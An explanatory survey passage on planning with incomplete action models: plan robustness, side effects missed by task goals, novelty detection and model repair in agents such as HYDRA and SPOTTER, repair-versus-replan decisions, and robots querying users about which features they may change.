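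This multiplication is correct only if the annotations are independent. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, notes that a designer may know of connections between them, for example that one action needs a certain fact whenever another action has a certain effect. The researchers say their approach could include such connections, but Nguyen thinks designers are less likely to be able to supply them.

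### A plan with three annotations

Suppose a robot has to remove an old stain from a rug, and its plan is to apply detergent and then bleach. The designer is unsure about three things:

- Detergent may work only on fresh stains (a possible precondition).
- Bleach may remove the stain (a possible add effect).
- Bleach may fade the rug (a possible delete effect on "color intact").

Three annotations give eight completions.

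| Detergent needs a fresh stain | Bleach removes the stain | Bleach fades the rug | Stain gone? | Color intact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the goal is only to remove the stain, the plan succeeds in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 0.75 when all weights are ½. If the designer is instead 90% sure that detergent needs a fresh stain, the detergent works with probability 0.1. When it fails, the bleach has a ½ chance of working, so the robustness is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. An abstract example by Nguyen and colleagues gives the same figures and also has three annotations, one of which does not affect the result.

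The calculation assumes that if detergent does not work on an old stain, nothing happens and the robot goes on to use the bleach. Nguyen calls this "generous" execution. Under strict execution, one failed action makes the whole plan fail. The plan then succeeds only in the four completions where detergent works on old stains, so its robustness is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.1 with the 90% estimate.

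Applying detergent twice would not improve the robustness under either rule, because if the detergent needs a fresh stain, it will fail both times. An annotation represents a fact that is fixed but unknown, unlike the one-in-ten chance that a box fails to move, which a second push can overcome. To raise the robustness, the planner has to find an action that doesn't depend on the same unknown fact.

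### Why robustness is hard to compute

The table for 20 annotations would have 1,048,576 rows. Nguyen and colleagues prove that computing robustness is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check. Researchers know of no efficient method for such problems, which are at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists.

The proof in Nguyen's thesis converts a known counting problem into a robustness problem. The counting problem can be illustrated with a factory that has several suppliers, each of which may or may not deliver a part, and several products, each of which needs a part from either of two suppliers. The problem is to count the combinations of reliable and unreliable suppliers that allow the factory to make every product. With three suppliers, a first product that needs supplier 1 or 2, and a second that needs supplier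 2 or 3, 5 of the 8 combinations work. Nguyen represents each supplier by an action with one possible add effect, and each product by an action that needs this effect. The plan's robustness is then 5/8, so a fast way to compute robustness would also be a fast way to count the combinations.

In practice, a program can translate the conditions for a plan's success into a logical formula and pass it to software that counts solutions. That gives the robustness of one plan. To search for a robust plan, Nguyen and colleagues convert the whole task into a conformant probabilistic planning problem. In such a problem, the agent is uncertain about the initial state and has to choose a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without observing anything along the way. The conversion works like this:

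1. For each annotation, create a hidden fact that never changes. It is true with a probability equal to the annotation's weight.
2. Give each action a separate conditional effect for every combination of its hidden facts. Bleach has two annotations, so it gets four. If both hidden facts are true, it removes the stain and fades the rug.
3. Create one possible initial state for each completion, with the same probability as that completion.
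4. Search for a plan that reaches the goal with probability of at least ρ, the robustness the designer requires.

They prove that a plan has a robustness of at least ρ in the original task exactly when it reaches the goal with probability at least ρ in the converted task. The conversion moves the uncertainty from the actions to the initial state, where existing planners can handle it. But an action with ten annotations needs 1,024 conditional effects in the converted task.

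### What robustness costs

Nguyen and colleagues tested the conversion with a planner called Probabilistic-FF. In one problem, the planner has to move three heavy containers in each direction between two cities, using robots to load them onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots have a 70% chance of being unable to load heavy containers, and they either all work or all fail. With robots from k manufacturers, the chance of success is therefore 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The table shows the number of actions in the plan.

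| Required robustness | 1 manufacturer available | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| 0.5 | None possible | 42 | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 0.7 | None possible | None possible | None possible | 58 | 66 |
| 0.8 | None possible | None possible | None possible | None possible | 66 |

With five manufacturers available, raising the requirement from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the planning time from about 246 to 551 seconds. The plan also grew from 48 to 66 actions because the planner used robots from all five. Nguyen and colleagues write that three manufacturers would have been enough. By their formula, two would be enough, since 1 − 0.7² is 0.51, and when only two were available the planner met the requirement with 42 actions. They attribute the unnecessary actions to a simplification in Probabilistic-FF that ignores most of the conditions on an action's effects.

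In a second problem, satellites take pictures with lenses made of materials that may be defective. With three materials, raising the required robustness from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthened the plan from 37 to 53 actions and the planning time from 26 to 217 seconds. With five materials, the planner found no plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, although one with 0.7075 existed.

A later planner, PISA, replaces exact robustness with upper and lower bounds that are easier to compute. In Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, PISA outperformed DeFault on most test problems in both plan quality and planning time.

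### Robust plans that do damage

Robustness measures only whether the plan reaches the goal, which in the stain example is removing the stain. With all weights at ½, detergent alone has a robustness of 0.5 and never fades the rug. Adding bleach raises the robustness to 0.75 but brings a 50% chance of fading the rug. A planner that maximizes robustness adds the bleach, because the annotation for fading doesn't affect robustness.

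Backup actions of this kind are the main way to make a plan more robust, as in the container problem, but each one may have side effects. The 66-action plan has 24 more actions than the plan that needed only two manufacturers, and the robustness measure would not reflect any damage those 24 actions did.

A plan can have a robustness of 1 and still do damage in every completion. Suppose the designer learns that bleach always removes the stain and always fades the rug, and lists both as definite effects. The plan "apply bleach" then reaches the goal and fades the rug in every completion. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a robot moves balls between rooms with a gripper that may not be clean, so picking up a ball has the possible add effect "ball dirty". If the goal is only to move the balls, this annotation does not affect the choice of plan.

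The rule for failed actions also leaves out harm. Under generous execution, an action whose preconditions are false changes nothing. If the gripper can't hold heavy balls, the model predicts that a heavy ball stays where it is, but a real gripper might lift it and drop it on somebody's foot. Strict execution would discourage the attempt by counting any failed action as a failure of the plan, but it would still treat dropping the ball the same as failing to lift it.

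The designer can add "color intact" to the goal, and the next table shows how this affects the robustness of three plans. "Equal weights" means every annotation has a weight of ½, and "90% sure" means the designer gives a weight of 0.9 to the possibility that detergent needs a fresh stain.

| Plan | Equal weights, goal is stain gone | Equal weights, color also in goal | 90% sure, goal is stain gone | 90% sure, color also in goal | Chance of fading |
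|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bleach | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Detergent, then bleach | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the longer goal makes the planner switch to detergent alone, as intended. But if detergent will probably not work, the planner uses bleach again, with a 50% chance of fading the rug. Under the longer goal, leaving the stain is just as bad as ruining the rug, and doing nothing has a robustness of 0. An owner who would rather keep a stained rug than risk a faded one needs to set a separate limit on the chance of fading.

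The longer goal also works only for effects that somebody thought of. If nobody realized that bleach might fade a rug, there is no annotation for it, and the color stays intact in every completion. Bleach therefore seems safe even though the goal mentions the color. Garland and Lesh's method would flag the bleach, since it treats every action as a possible threat to a fact in the goal unless the designer has ruled this out. But it produces many warnings. The plans in their two experiments averaged 49 and 72 risks, although they were only seven and ten actions long. And if the model has no fact for the strength of the rug's fibers, neither method can warn that bleach may weaken them.

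The way people do a task may reveal a fact missing from the planning model. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang describe a robot that packs items into boxes. The designer's model omits the fact that some materials are fragile, so the robot stacks items until each box is full. People who know which items are fragile would pack them differently. Their method searches for small additions to the model that would explain recorded examples of people doing the task, then looks for a plan that is likely to succeed under the various candidate models. The method can find only facts that influenced what people did in the recordings.

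### Action models learned from data

Planning researchers have usually written the action descriptions and the goal together, so the goal covered the changes that mattered in the model. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that the goal is less likely to cover these changes when a program learns the descriptions from data and somebody else writes the goal. They define a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal does not explicitly prescribe, whether or not it is harmful.

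Some of the problems they foresee arise because the person writing the goal did not build the model. Someone who writes down every fact about a room has to think about the vase in it, but someone who only asks a robot to cross the room may not think of it. The person may also not know that the model contains a fact about vases, and so leave it out of the goal. Or they may misunderstand a term, for example by assuming that "small" in the model covers objects that it doesn't.

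Other problems come from the model itself. It may have no fact that represents some kind of damage, or it may wrongly predict that no action can cause that damage. In the second case, even a careful person may see no need to mention the damage in the goal.

Klassen and colleagues also expect that more people without training will write goals, or that programs will derive goals from instructions in ordinary language. People who give such instructions may assume that the planner will follow social norms, such as not injuring anyone, without being told to.

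Learned models could also make planning safer. A general-purpose model may contain thousands of facts beyond those a given task needs, such as whether each vase is broken. A planner with such a model can predict that its plan will break a vase even if the goal doesn't mention vases, and can then try to avoid breaking it or ask the user about it.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, show how a planner can do this without asking. In one of their examples, a truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil in every grid cell it touches, and animals can't enter those cells afterwards. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts off a beaver and a raccoon. If it also cleans up a few of the cells, they can get through. The researchers convert the problem into one of finding the cheapest plan, using one of three measures:

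- the number of facts that the plan changes;
- the number of possible goals that other agents can no longer reach;
- the number of those goals that other agents can no longer reach if they keep to particular policies.

The first measure requires no information about anyone else, but it counts a moved chair and a broken vase as one change each. The other two focus on changes that hinder others, but they require a list of what others may want to do. In these experiments, the researchers wrote both the list and the action descriptions by hand, and they included the oil in the descriptions. Like an impact penalty, all three measures would miss the oil if a learned model left out that effect of driving.

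Klassen and colleagues therefore recommend that programs learn more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires. They also propose new benchmarks, because the goals in the standard planning competitions are assumed to describe everything people want. In the 2006 competition's exploding-blocks problem, for example, a planner could destroy the table without penalty once its tower was finished.

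The same recommendation applies to action descriptions that a language model writes. If a developer tests them by checking whether the resulting plans reach their goals, some plans will fail, and those failures will reveal many of the missing preconditions. No such test will reveal a missing "rug clean" effect. To find it, the developer would have to compare the whole room before and after each action, including the parts that no task uses.

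## Adapting to things absent from the model

A designer can mark an effect as possible only if the model contains a fact that represents it. Most planners also make the closed-world assumption, treating any object missing from the model as nonexistent. A novelty is an object, property or rule missing from the robot's model. A robot that encounters one has to correct the model as it works or continue with a wrong one.

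### Goals about objects nobody has seen yet

A rescue team can't give a robot a list of the injured people in a building, because the robot's job is to find them. If the model contains no injured people, a closed-world planner treats the goal "report every injured person" as already achieved, so it doesn't plan a search of the building.

*Planning for human-robot teaming in open worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) adapts existing planners to this kind of work. It lets people state goals about objects that the planner doesn't yet know of, which Talamadupula calls open world goals in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming*. An example would be "for any injured person in any room, report where they are", which makes searching a room worthwhile. A monitor follows the robot's progress, and the planner replans as new information arrives. It can also leave some goals unachieved, for example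 by skipping a distant room when time is short.

An earlier paper, *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, describes this as planning in a world that is "open with respect to objects". The designer knows that there may be people and rooms, but not which ones. In the same way, a goal such as "keep any rug clean" could protect rugs missing from the box robot's map. The designer would still have to think of rugs, and the robot would have to recognize one.

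### Comparing predictions with observations

The US defense research agency DARPA set up a program called SAIL-ON to study AI systems that face unexpected changes in their environment, including new kinds of objects and new rules. One result was HYDRA, which Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues introduced in 2022. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes it in full.

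They define a novelty as an unexpected change that permanently alters the environment. The model should already cover ordinary uncertainty, such as one push in ten failing, but a lasting rise in the failure rate to one in three is a novelty.

HYDRA's planning language, PDDL+, describes both the agent's actions and things that happen without the agent. In a version of the game Angry Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event. Because each is described separately, the agent may need to correct only one number if gravity changes.

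HYDRA has three ways to detect a novelty. It checks for objects it can't classify, compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and compares what happened during a plan with what its model predicted. For the last of these, it calculates an inconsistency score:

C = (1 / |τ|) · Σ γⁱ · (distance between the observed and predicted states at step i),

where |τ| is the length of the observed trajectory and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less because small errors in sensing and rounding build up over time. The designer sets a threshold by hand, and HYDRA ignores scores below it.

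Suppose the box robot's model predicts that every push moves the box one cell, but on a thick rug the box moves only 0.8 of a cell. After three pushes, the model predicts positions of 1, 2 and 3, but the observed positions are 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. With γ = 0.9, the score is (0.9 · 0.2 + 0.81 · 0.4 + 0.729 · 0.6) / 3, or about 0.31. If the threshold is 0.1, HYDRA would look for a correction to the model.

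### Searching for a correction

The search works as follows:

1. The designer lists the numbers in the model that the program may change, with a fixed step size for each.
2. The program changes one number by one step, up or down, and does this for every number on the list.
3. It simulates the old plan in each changed model and recalculates the inconsistency score.
4. It picks the most promising version, favoring a low score and few changes, and tries adding another step to it.
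5. It stops when the score falls below the threshold.

If the box robot can change its model's distance per push in steps of 0.1, lowering it by one step halves the score to 0.16, and lowering it by another brings the score to zero. The model then predicts the box's movement on the rug perfectly, but it still contains nothing about dirt.

To save time, Mohan and colleagues also use a version of the search that changes only one number in each candidate. This suits their experiments, which have only one novelty at a time. The novelty appears between attempts at the task, called episodes, and stays until the trial ends.

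### How well HYDRA recovers

Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in three simulated environments. In CartPole++, the agent pushes a cart in four directions to balance a pole on it. In Science Birds, their version of Angry Birds, it launches birds at pigs. In PogoStick, a task based on Minecraft, it gathers materials and builds a pogo stick.

After the cart became ten times heavier, HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum, then returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. An agent that learned by trial and error alone fell to about 20% and reached only about 40% after 300 episodes. In one run, HYDRA corrected its model by adding 9 to the cart's original mass of 1, which was exactly right. A person can read a correction like this and judge whether it makes sense. The search for a correction took 1.34 seconds on average when it changed one number and 19 seconds when it could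 combine changes.

One episode doesn't always provide enough evidence for a correct repair. After the researchers quadrupled the force of each push, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong correction first and fixed it after later episodes. Recovery was also slower in Science Birds, where gravity increased in episode 7. The time HYDRA needed to find a useful correction varied greatly between trials, though it had recovered by episode 28.

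HYDRA can also take advantage of helpful changes. In PogoStick, the researchers increased the number of logs the agent got from a tree. HYDRA corrected its model after one episode and then needed fewer actions, so its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000.

### Detection and false alarms

HYDRA's check for unfamiliar objects relies on a classifier that recognized all 13 known object types in Science Birds. Mohan and colleagues report a 100% detection rate on six types of level with new objects. They also mention that the classifier labeled a new orange bird as a familiar red one, so HYDRA didn't report it as new.

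The check on rewards worked for some novelties and not others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the novelty has a larger reward error than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Novelty in Science Birds | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Gravity stops affecting birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly gives health to nearby pigs | 0.865 |
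| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills birds | 0.764 |
| A blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| A new type of block | 0.536 |
| A new object teleports birds | 0.530 |
| A storm pushes birds | 0.528 |

For the first four, the researchers could eliminate false alarms by setting a high enough threshold, but the threshold needed ranged from 1.86 to 2.97. A designer who doesn't know which novelty to expect can't choose the right threshold, and a high threshold also misses more real changes. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate for the complete agent.

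In Science Birds, HYDRA starts adapting only after the reward error or the inconsistency score has been too high for more than three episodes in a row. Waiting makes a chance result less likely to trigger a repair. But if a novelty caused damage in every episode, the damage would occur at least four times before HYDRA changed its model.

### Learning a new action

If an agent needs an action that its model doesn't contain, correcting the model's numbers is not enough. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) gives the example of a robot that has to turn on a light at the end of a corridor but encounters a door missing from its planning model. The robot has no skill for opening doors, although it could open this one with the right combination of small movements.

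Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, present an agent that learns such combinations by trial and error. In their example, a ball blocks a locked door. The agent's planning model has no action for moving the ball out of the way, so the planner finds no plan. SPOTTER then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent explores, at first by moving randomly, until it reaches a state from which the planner can find a plan. Here, this happens once it has moved the ball aside.
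2. The program works backward through that plan to find which facts have to be true for it to succeed, such as "door not blocked".
3. It uses reinforcement learning to find a reliable way of making those facts true.
4. It works out the conditions under which this usually succeeds, and adds the result to the model as a new action.

SPOTTER learned to move the ball within 20,000 episodes and then used the new action to reach a different goal without further learning. Agents that used reinforcement learning alone needed 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes. But the learned movements were specific to the room and would fail if the door were even one cell higher or lower.

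SPOTTER makes more cautious assumptions about a new action's possible side effects than most planners do. It marks every fact as unknown after the action, except those it has learned the action makes true. If the goal includes "rug clean", the planner can't assume that the rug stays clean when the ball is moved. As with Garland and Lesh's method, this protects the rug only if the goal includes it.

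*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that starts learning when an action in its plan fails to have the expected effect. The researchers tested it on a grid based on Minecraft, with changes such as a crafting table that was on fire or trees that the agent could break only with an axe. The next table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with an agent that used reinforcement learning to adapt a previously learned policy.

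| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | RAPid-Learn: success | Adapted policy: steps | Adapted policy: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new type of tree | 28,500 | 95% | Did not converge | – |
| Axe needed and table on fire, tools at hand | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Axe needed, agent must find it | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| Table on fire, agent must find water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
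| Trees give planks instead of logs | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 44 times as fast as the other agent in the four cases where both succeeded. It had a lower success rate on the last change, although a version with simpler exploration reached 96%.

### Changes that don't affect the task

RAPid-Learn responds to a novelty only when an action fails. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are working on other kinds of novelty, including detrimental ones. If the box robot used the same method, it could dirty a rug on every trip and never start learning, because every push would move the box as expected.

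Many researchers define the problem by its effect on the task. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) defines the unforeseen "situations" that robots encounter as states that could prevent the usual solution from working. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to recognize changes that are "impactful to task accomplishment". These definitions are sensible for building a capable agent, but they exclude side effects that don't interfere with the task, such as a dirty rug.

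HYDRA can react to a change that causes no failure, as it did when trees gave more logs. This makes it more likely to detect a side effect, but only if the effect changes something included in the comparison. Designers restrict the comparison to what matters for the task. For Science Birds, the inconsistency score counts only whether each pig survived and how high each bird flew. For CartPole++, it covers only the cart's position and the pole's angle. If the cart knocked over a vase without slowing down, the score would stay the same.

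Comparing every variable the agent can sense would add noise with each one, so the designer would have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold, which could hide small changes. The comparison still couldn't include dirt the robot can't sense.

HYDRA can also leave a badly wrong model unchanged if the model's predictions are good enough. When the researchers roughly doubled gravity in CartPole++, performance stayed good and HYDRA made no repair. That is reasonable for balancing a pole, but a designer can't assume that a model is correct just because the agent hasn't changed it.

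In another Science Birds test, the damage did affect the task. Hitting one pig made a platform collapse, and the falling blocks protected a second pig. HYDRA learned to shoot the pigs in the opposite order, which raised its success rate from zero to about 50%. HYDRA reorders tasks by moving a failed one to the end of its list, so it would have kept the original order if the collapse had left the second pig exposed.

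HYDRA's check for unfamiliar objects is its most useful part for preventing side effects because it doesn't depend on the task. It could detect an unknown rug before a robot touched it. In the experiments, however, HYDRA responded to an unknown object by shooting a bird at it in Science Birds and picking it up in PogoStick, whereas a household robot would do better to go around it.

### Harm from exploring

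An agent that learns by trial and error has to take actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned. RAPid-Learn makes the agent favor unfamiliar actions and sometimes start an episode by going to an unfamiliar object. This helps the agent find a solution sooner, but it also leads the agent toward the things whose dangers it has learned least about.

RAPid-Learn penalizes some irreversible actions. While learning, the agent receives 1,000 points for reaching a state from which it can continue its plan to the goal, and loses one point for each ordinary step. If it reaches its target state but has made the goal unattainable, for example by using up materials it needs, it loses 350 points. There would be no penalty for breaking a vase if the goal remained attainable. If breaking it saved two steps, the agent would gain two points and so would learn to do it.

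Simulated environments also reset after each episode, but damage to a real room remains. At one step per second, the 28,500 steps RAPid-Learn needed for the new type of tree would take a robot about eight hours. Goel and colleagues list real robots as future work and note that trial and error is much more costly for them. A developer could let the robot practice in a simulator, but the simulator would need to include the novelty, and it may omit the same things as the planning model.

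### Agents that write their own models

HYDRA can change only numbers that a designer has listed. An agent based on a language model can write a new model as a computer program and add whatever concepts seem missing. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it takes compared with people.

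Rodionov compared four versions of an agent that uses Codex, OpenAI's coding program:

- one kept a description of the game in words;
- one also had to maintain a program that simulated the game;
- one received additional prompts to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules;
- one also had to replay its past actions in the program and reproduce every recorded observation exactly.

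All four agents could write and run code, and they played the 25 public games, which the makers of ARC-AGI-3 consider easier than the private ones. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with replay had the highest score in every setting, sometimes by a small margin, but it also used far more computing resources. Requiring a program didn't always help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that used only words did better than the agent that had to maintain a program without simplifying or checking it.

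With the replay check, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest reasoning setting, the words-only version also completed every level, in 41% fewer actions than the baseline.

The replay check is promising for side effects because it covers everything on the screen. If a tile changes color when the player crosses it, a program that leaves this out fails the check, even if the color doesn't affect winning. HYDRA's comparison in Science Birds would miss such a change. Rodionov points out that exact matching can reveal overlooked clues but can also make the agent spend effort on irrelevant details. For a robot in a home, some details that are irrelevant to its task might be damage.

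But developers may have little reason to use the check if an agent does almost as well without it. Passing the check also shows only that the program fits what has already happened. If the agent has never crossed a certain tile, a program that predicts nothing unusual there will pass. The agent therefore learns about a harmful effect from its own experience only after causing it at least once.

A robot could at least avoid causing the same side effect many more times. The replay version's files include a tool that carries out a plan one action at a time and stops as soon as an observation differs from the prediction. A robot with such a tool could stop after the first push dirtied the rug, if it could see the dirt. Rodionov's prompts never mention the tool, so the agent had to find it before using it.

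Judging a learned model by its usefulness for planning is a weaker test. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes an agent that builds a symbolic model of a game by exploring without a set goal. The researchers then ran two plans in the model and in the real game, and checked whether the same plan earned more reward in both. This test would not reveal that the model lacks a rug if the rug has no effect on the reward, and neither would training a model to predict value.

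### When to repair, replan or give up

An agent that detects a problem still has to decide what to do about its current plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives the best choice from how much of the plan the problem has disrupted. The depth of the disruption, d, is the share of the remaining actions that can no longer run or that depend on such actions. The values of the three options are:

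- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · δ_R(d) · n;
- replan: V − c_P − σ · δ_P · n;
- abandon: W.

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and W is what the agent gets by giving up or handing the problem to a person. Δ(d) is how much worse a repaired plan is than a new one. c_R(d) and c_P are the penalties for computing a repair and a new plan. The remaining terms give the penalty for changing a plan that other people or agents rely on, where n is the number of actions left in the plan, δ is the average change per action, and σ is the penalty per unit of change.

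Suppose V is 100, W is 20, making a new plan subtracts 15 from V, and repairing the old one subtracts 50d for computing and lost quality combined. If nobody else relies on the plan, repairing is better when d is below 0.3 and replanning is better above that. In a plan of ten actions that each depend on the one before, one randomly chosen failure disrupts 5.5 actions on average, so d is 0.55, repairing is worth 72.5 and replanning is worth 85. If the ten actions instead form five independent pairs, a failure disrupts only 1.5 actions on average, so d is 0.15 and repairing is worth 92.5, which is more than replanning.

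The better choice between replanning and repairing can change if other people rely on the plan. Suppose each unit of change lowers the plan's value by 3, and the ten-action chain changes by 8 units if the agent replans but only 2.75 if it repairs. Replanning is then worth 61 and repairing 64.25. As AI models reduce the resources needed for planning, this penalty becomes the main reason to keep an existing plan, and Tewari proves that it is the only reason if replanning requires no resources. Penalizing changes could also help prevent side effects, because a quick replan may replace a route that a person has checked and approved with one that nobody has checked.

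In this theory, however, a disruption means that actions can no longer run. If the box robot sees dirt on the rug after its first push, all its remaining pushes still work, so d is zero. Continuing is worth the full 100, so the robot carries on. Tewari also shows that measuring a disruption is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's choice, so a robot that knows its plan still works has no reason to inspect the rug.

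A designer could fix this by subtracting expected harm from the value of each option. If the current plan needs three more pushes across the rug, each doing 10 units of harm, and a new plan could avoid the rug, continuing is worth 70 and replanning 85, so the robot should replan. If every route needs three pushes across the rug and each does 100 units of harm, continuing is worth −200 and replanning −215, so the robot should give up or call someone, which is worth 20.

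## Asking which features may be changed

If a robot calls someone only after it has dirtied a rug, the call comes too late to protect that rug. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, propose that the robot ask first. They divide the state features of a factored MDP into three groups:

- free features, which the robot knows it may change, such as its own location;
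- locked features, which it knows it must not change, such as the position of a priceless vase;
- unknown features, which the user may or may not want left alone.

The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission. Its model already predicts how each action changes each feature, and the robot lacks only the user's opinion of those changes. The method therefore addresses effects that a model predicts but doesn't penalize.

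In the main example, an office robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move boxes or open doors. Door 1 is already open, and doors 2 and 3 are closed. The robot has four routes worth considering, from fastest to slowest:

1. Cross the carpet and dirty it.
2. Go through door 1, move box 1 and open door 2.
3. Go through door 1, move box 2 and open door 2.
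4. Go through door 1, walk around the boxes and open door 2.

The user knows whether the boxes contain something fragile, but the robot doesn't. Every route changes at least one unknown feature, so the robot can't take any of them without permission.

### Computing a safe policy

The robot finds its policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximizes

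Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the reward, under two conditions:

- For every state s′, the visits agree with the transition probabilities: Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′), plus 1 if s′ is the starting state.
- x(s, a) = 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The second condition rules out even small risks. If a push has a 1% chance of knocking over a locked vase, the robot can't make that push. The condition also forbids temporary changes, so the robot may not open an unknown door even if it would close the door behind it. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension with "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end.

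### Which features matter

Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, and some answers would make no difference. A feature is relevant if the robot's best safe policy would change it under some combination of answers. The paper calls these best policies "dominating", and its search for them works as follows:

1. Plan as if every unknown feature were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
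2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The best route now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
3. Keep locking combinations of the relevant features found so far, and add any new feature that a resulting plan changes. Locking the carpet and box 1 brings in box 2.
4. Stop when no combination is left to check.

The search skips a combination if an earlier plan already covers it. For example, locking only box 1 doesn't change the best plan, which crosses the carpet and never touches the box. In the office, the search skips 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features. Box 3 and door 3 never come up in the search, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the work, but irrelevant features don't.

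### Choosing a question by minimax regret

Suppose the robot already has a safe but slow policy and may interrupt the user only once, with a question about at most k features. The best choice depends on answers it hasn't heard yet. Let c be the set of features that are really free, and u(q, c) the value of the best safe policy once the user has answered question q. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ],

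where q′ is any other question about k features. In words, it is the most the robot could lose by asking q when a different question would have been better. The robot asks the question whose maximum regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had used the same criterion to choose questions about rewards.

A small example, adapted from slides by Zhang and colleagues, has three carpets and k = 2. Crossing carpets A and B is the fastest route. Crossing A and walking around B takes 1 extra step, crossing only C takes 10, and avoiding all three takes 20.

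| Question | Worst case | Extra steps after this question | Extra steps after the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Only C is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | A and B are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | A and B are free, C is locked | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot asks about A and C, although the fastest route crosses A and B. B matters little because walking around it takes one step, while C gives the robot another option if the user says no to A.

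This criterion does not account for how likely each answer is. If each carpet independently had a 95% chance of being free, asking about A and B would lead to 1.05 extra steps on average, and asking about A and C would lead to 1.48. Asking about A and B is the better choice when that chance exceeds about 91%.

### Comparison with other ways of choosing

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, so a safe route always existed. Their algorithm found a minimax-regret question every time, as did an exhaustive search through all questions about relevant features. The exhaustive search slowed down so quickly as questions covered more carpets that the paper shows its computing time only for questions about one, two or three.

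The algorithm is faster because it can discard some questions without evaluating them. If question q′ covers no more of the features that matter in question q's worst case than q does, then q′ can't have a lower maximum regret than q.

The main alternative was Chain of Adversaries, a greedy heuristic that starts with the features the most valuable policy would change. In the carpet example it selects A and B, which gives a regret of 10 instead of 1. It runs faster than the new algorithm and often did as well on small questions, but it did worse on larger ones. The difference was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

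### Finding a safe policy or proving that none exists

The 2018 algorithm improves on a safe policy that the robot already has, but the office robot doesn't have one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. It starts with an estimated probability that each feature may be changed, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

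Suppose it has two routes to the switch. Both open the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other moves a box. There are two ways for the questions to end:

- No safe policy exists if each route includes at least one locked feature. Locking the door is enough, and so is locking both the carpet and the box.
- A safe policy exists if no set of locked features blocks every route. The smallest blocking sets are {door} and {carpet, box}, so the robot needs a yes about one feature in each.

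Both problems are versions of set cover, which means choosing as few items as possible to account for every set on a list. In ordinary set cover the solver picks the items, but here the robot can pick only the question, and the user's answer determines which of the two lists gets shorter.

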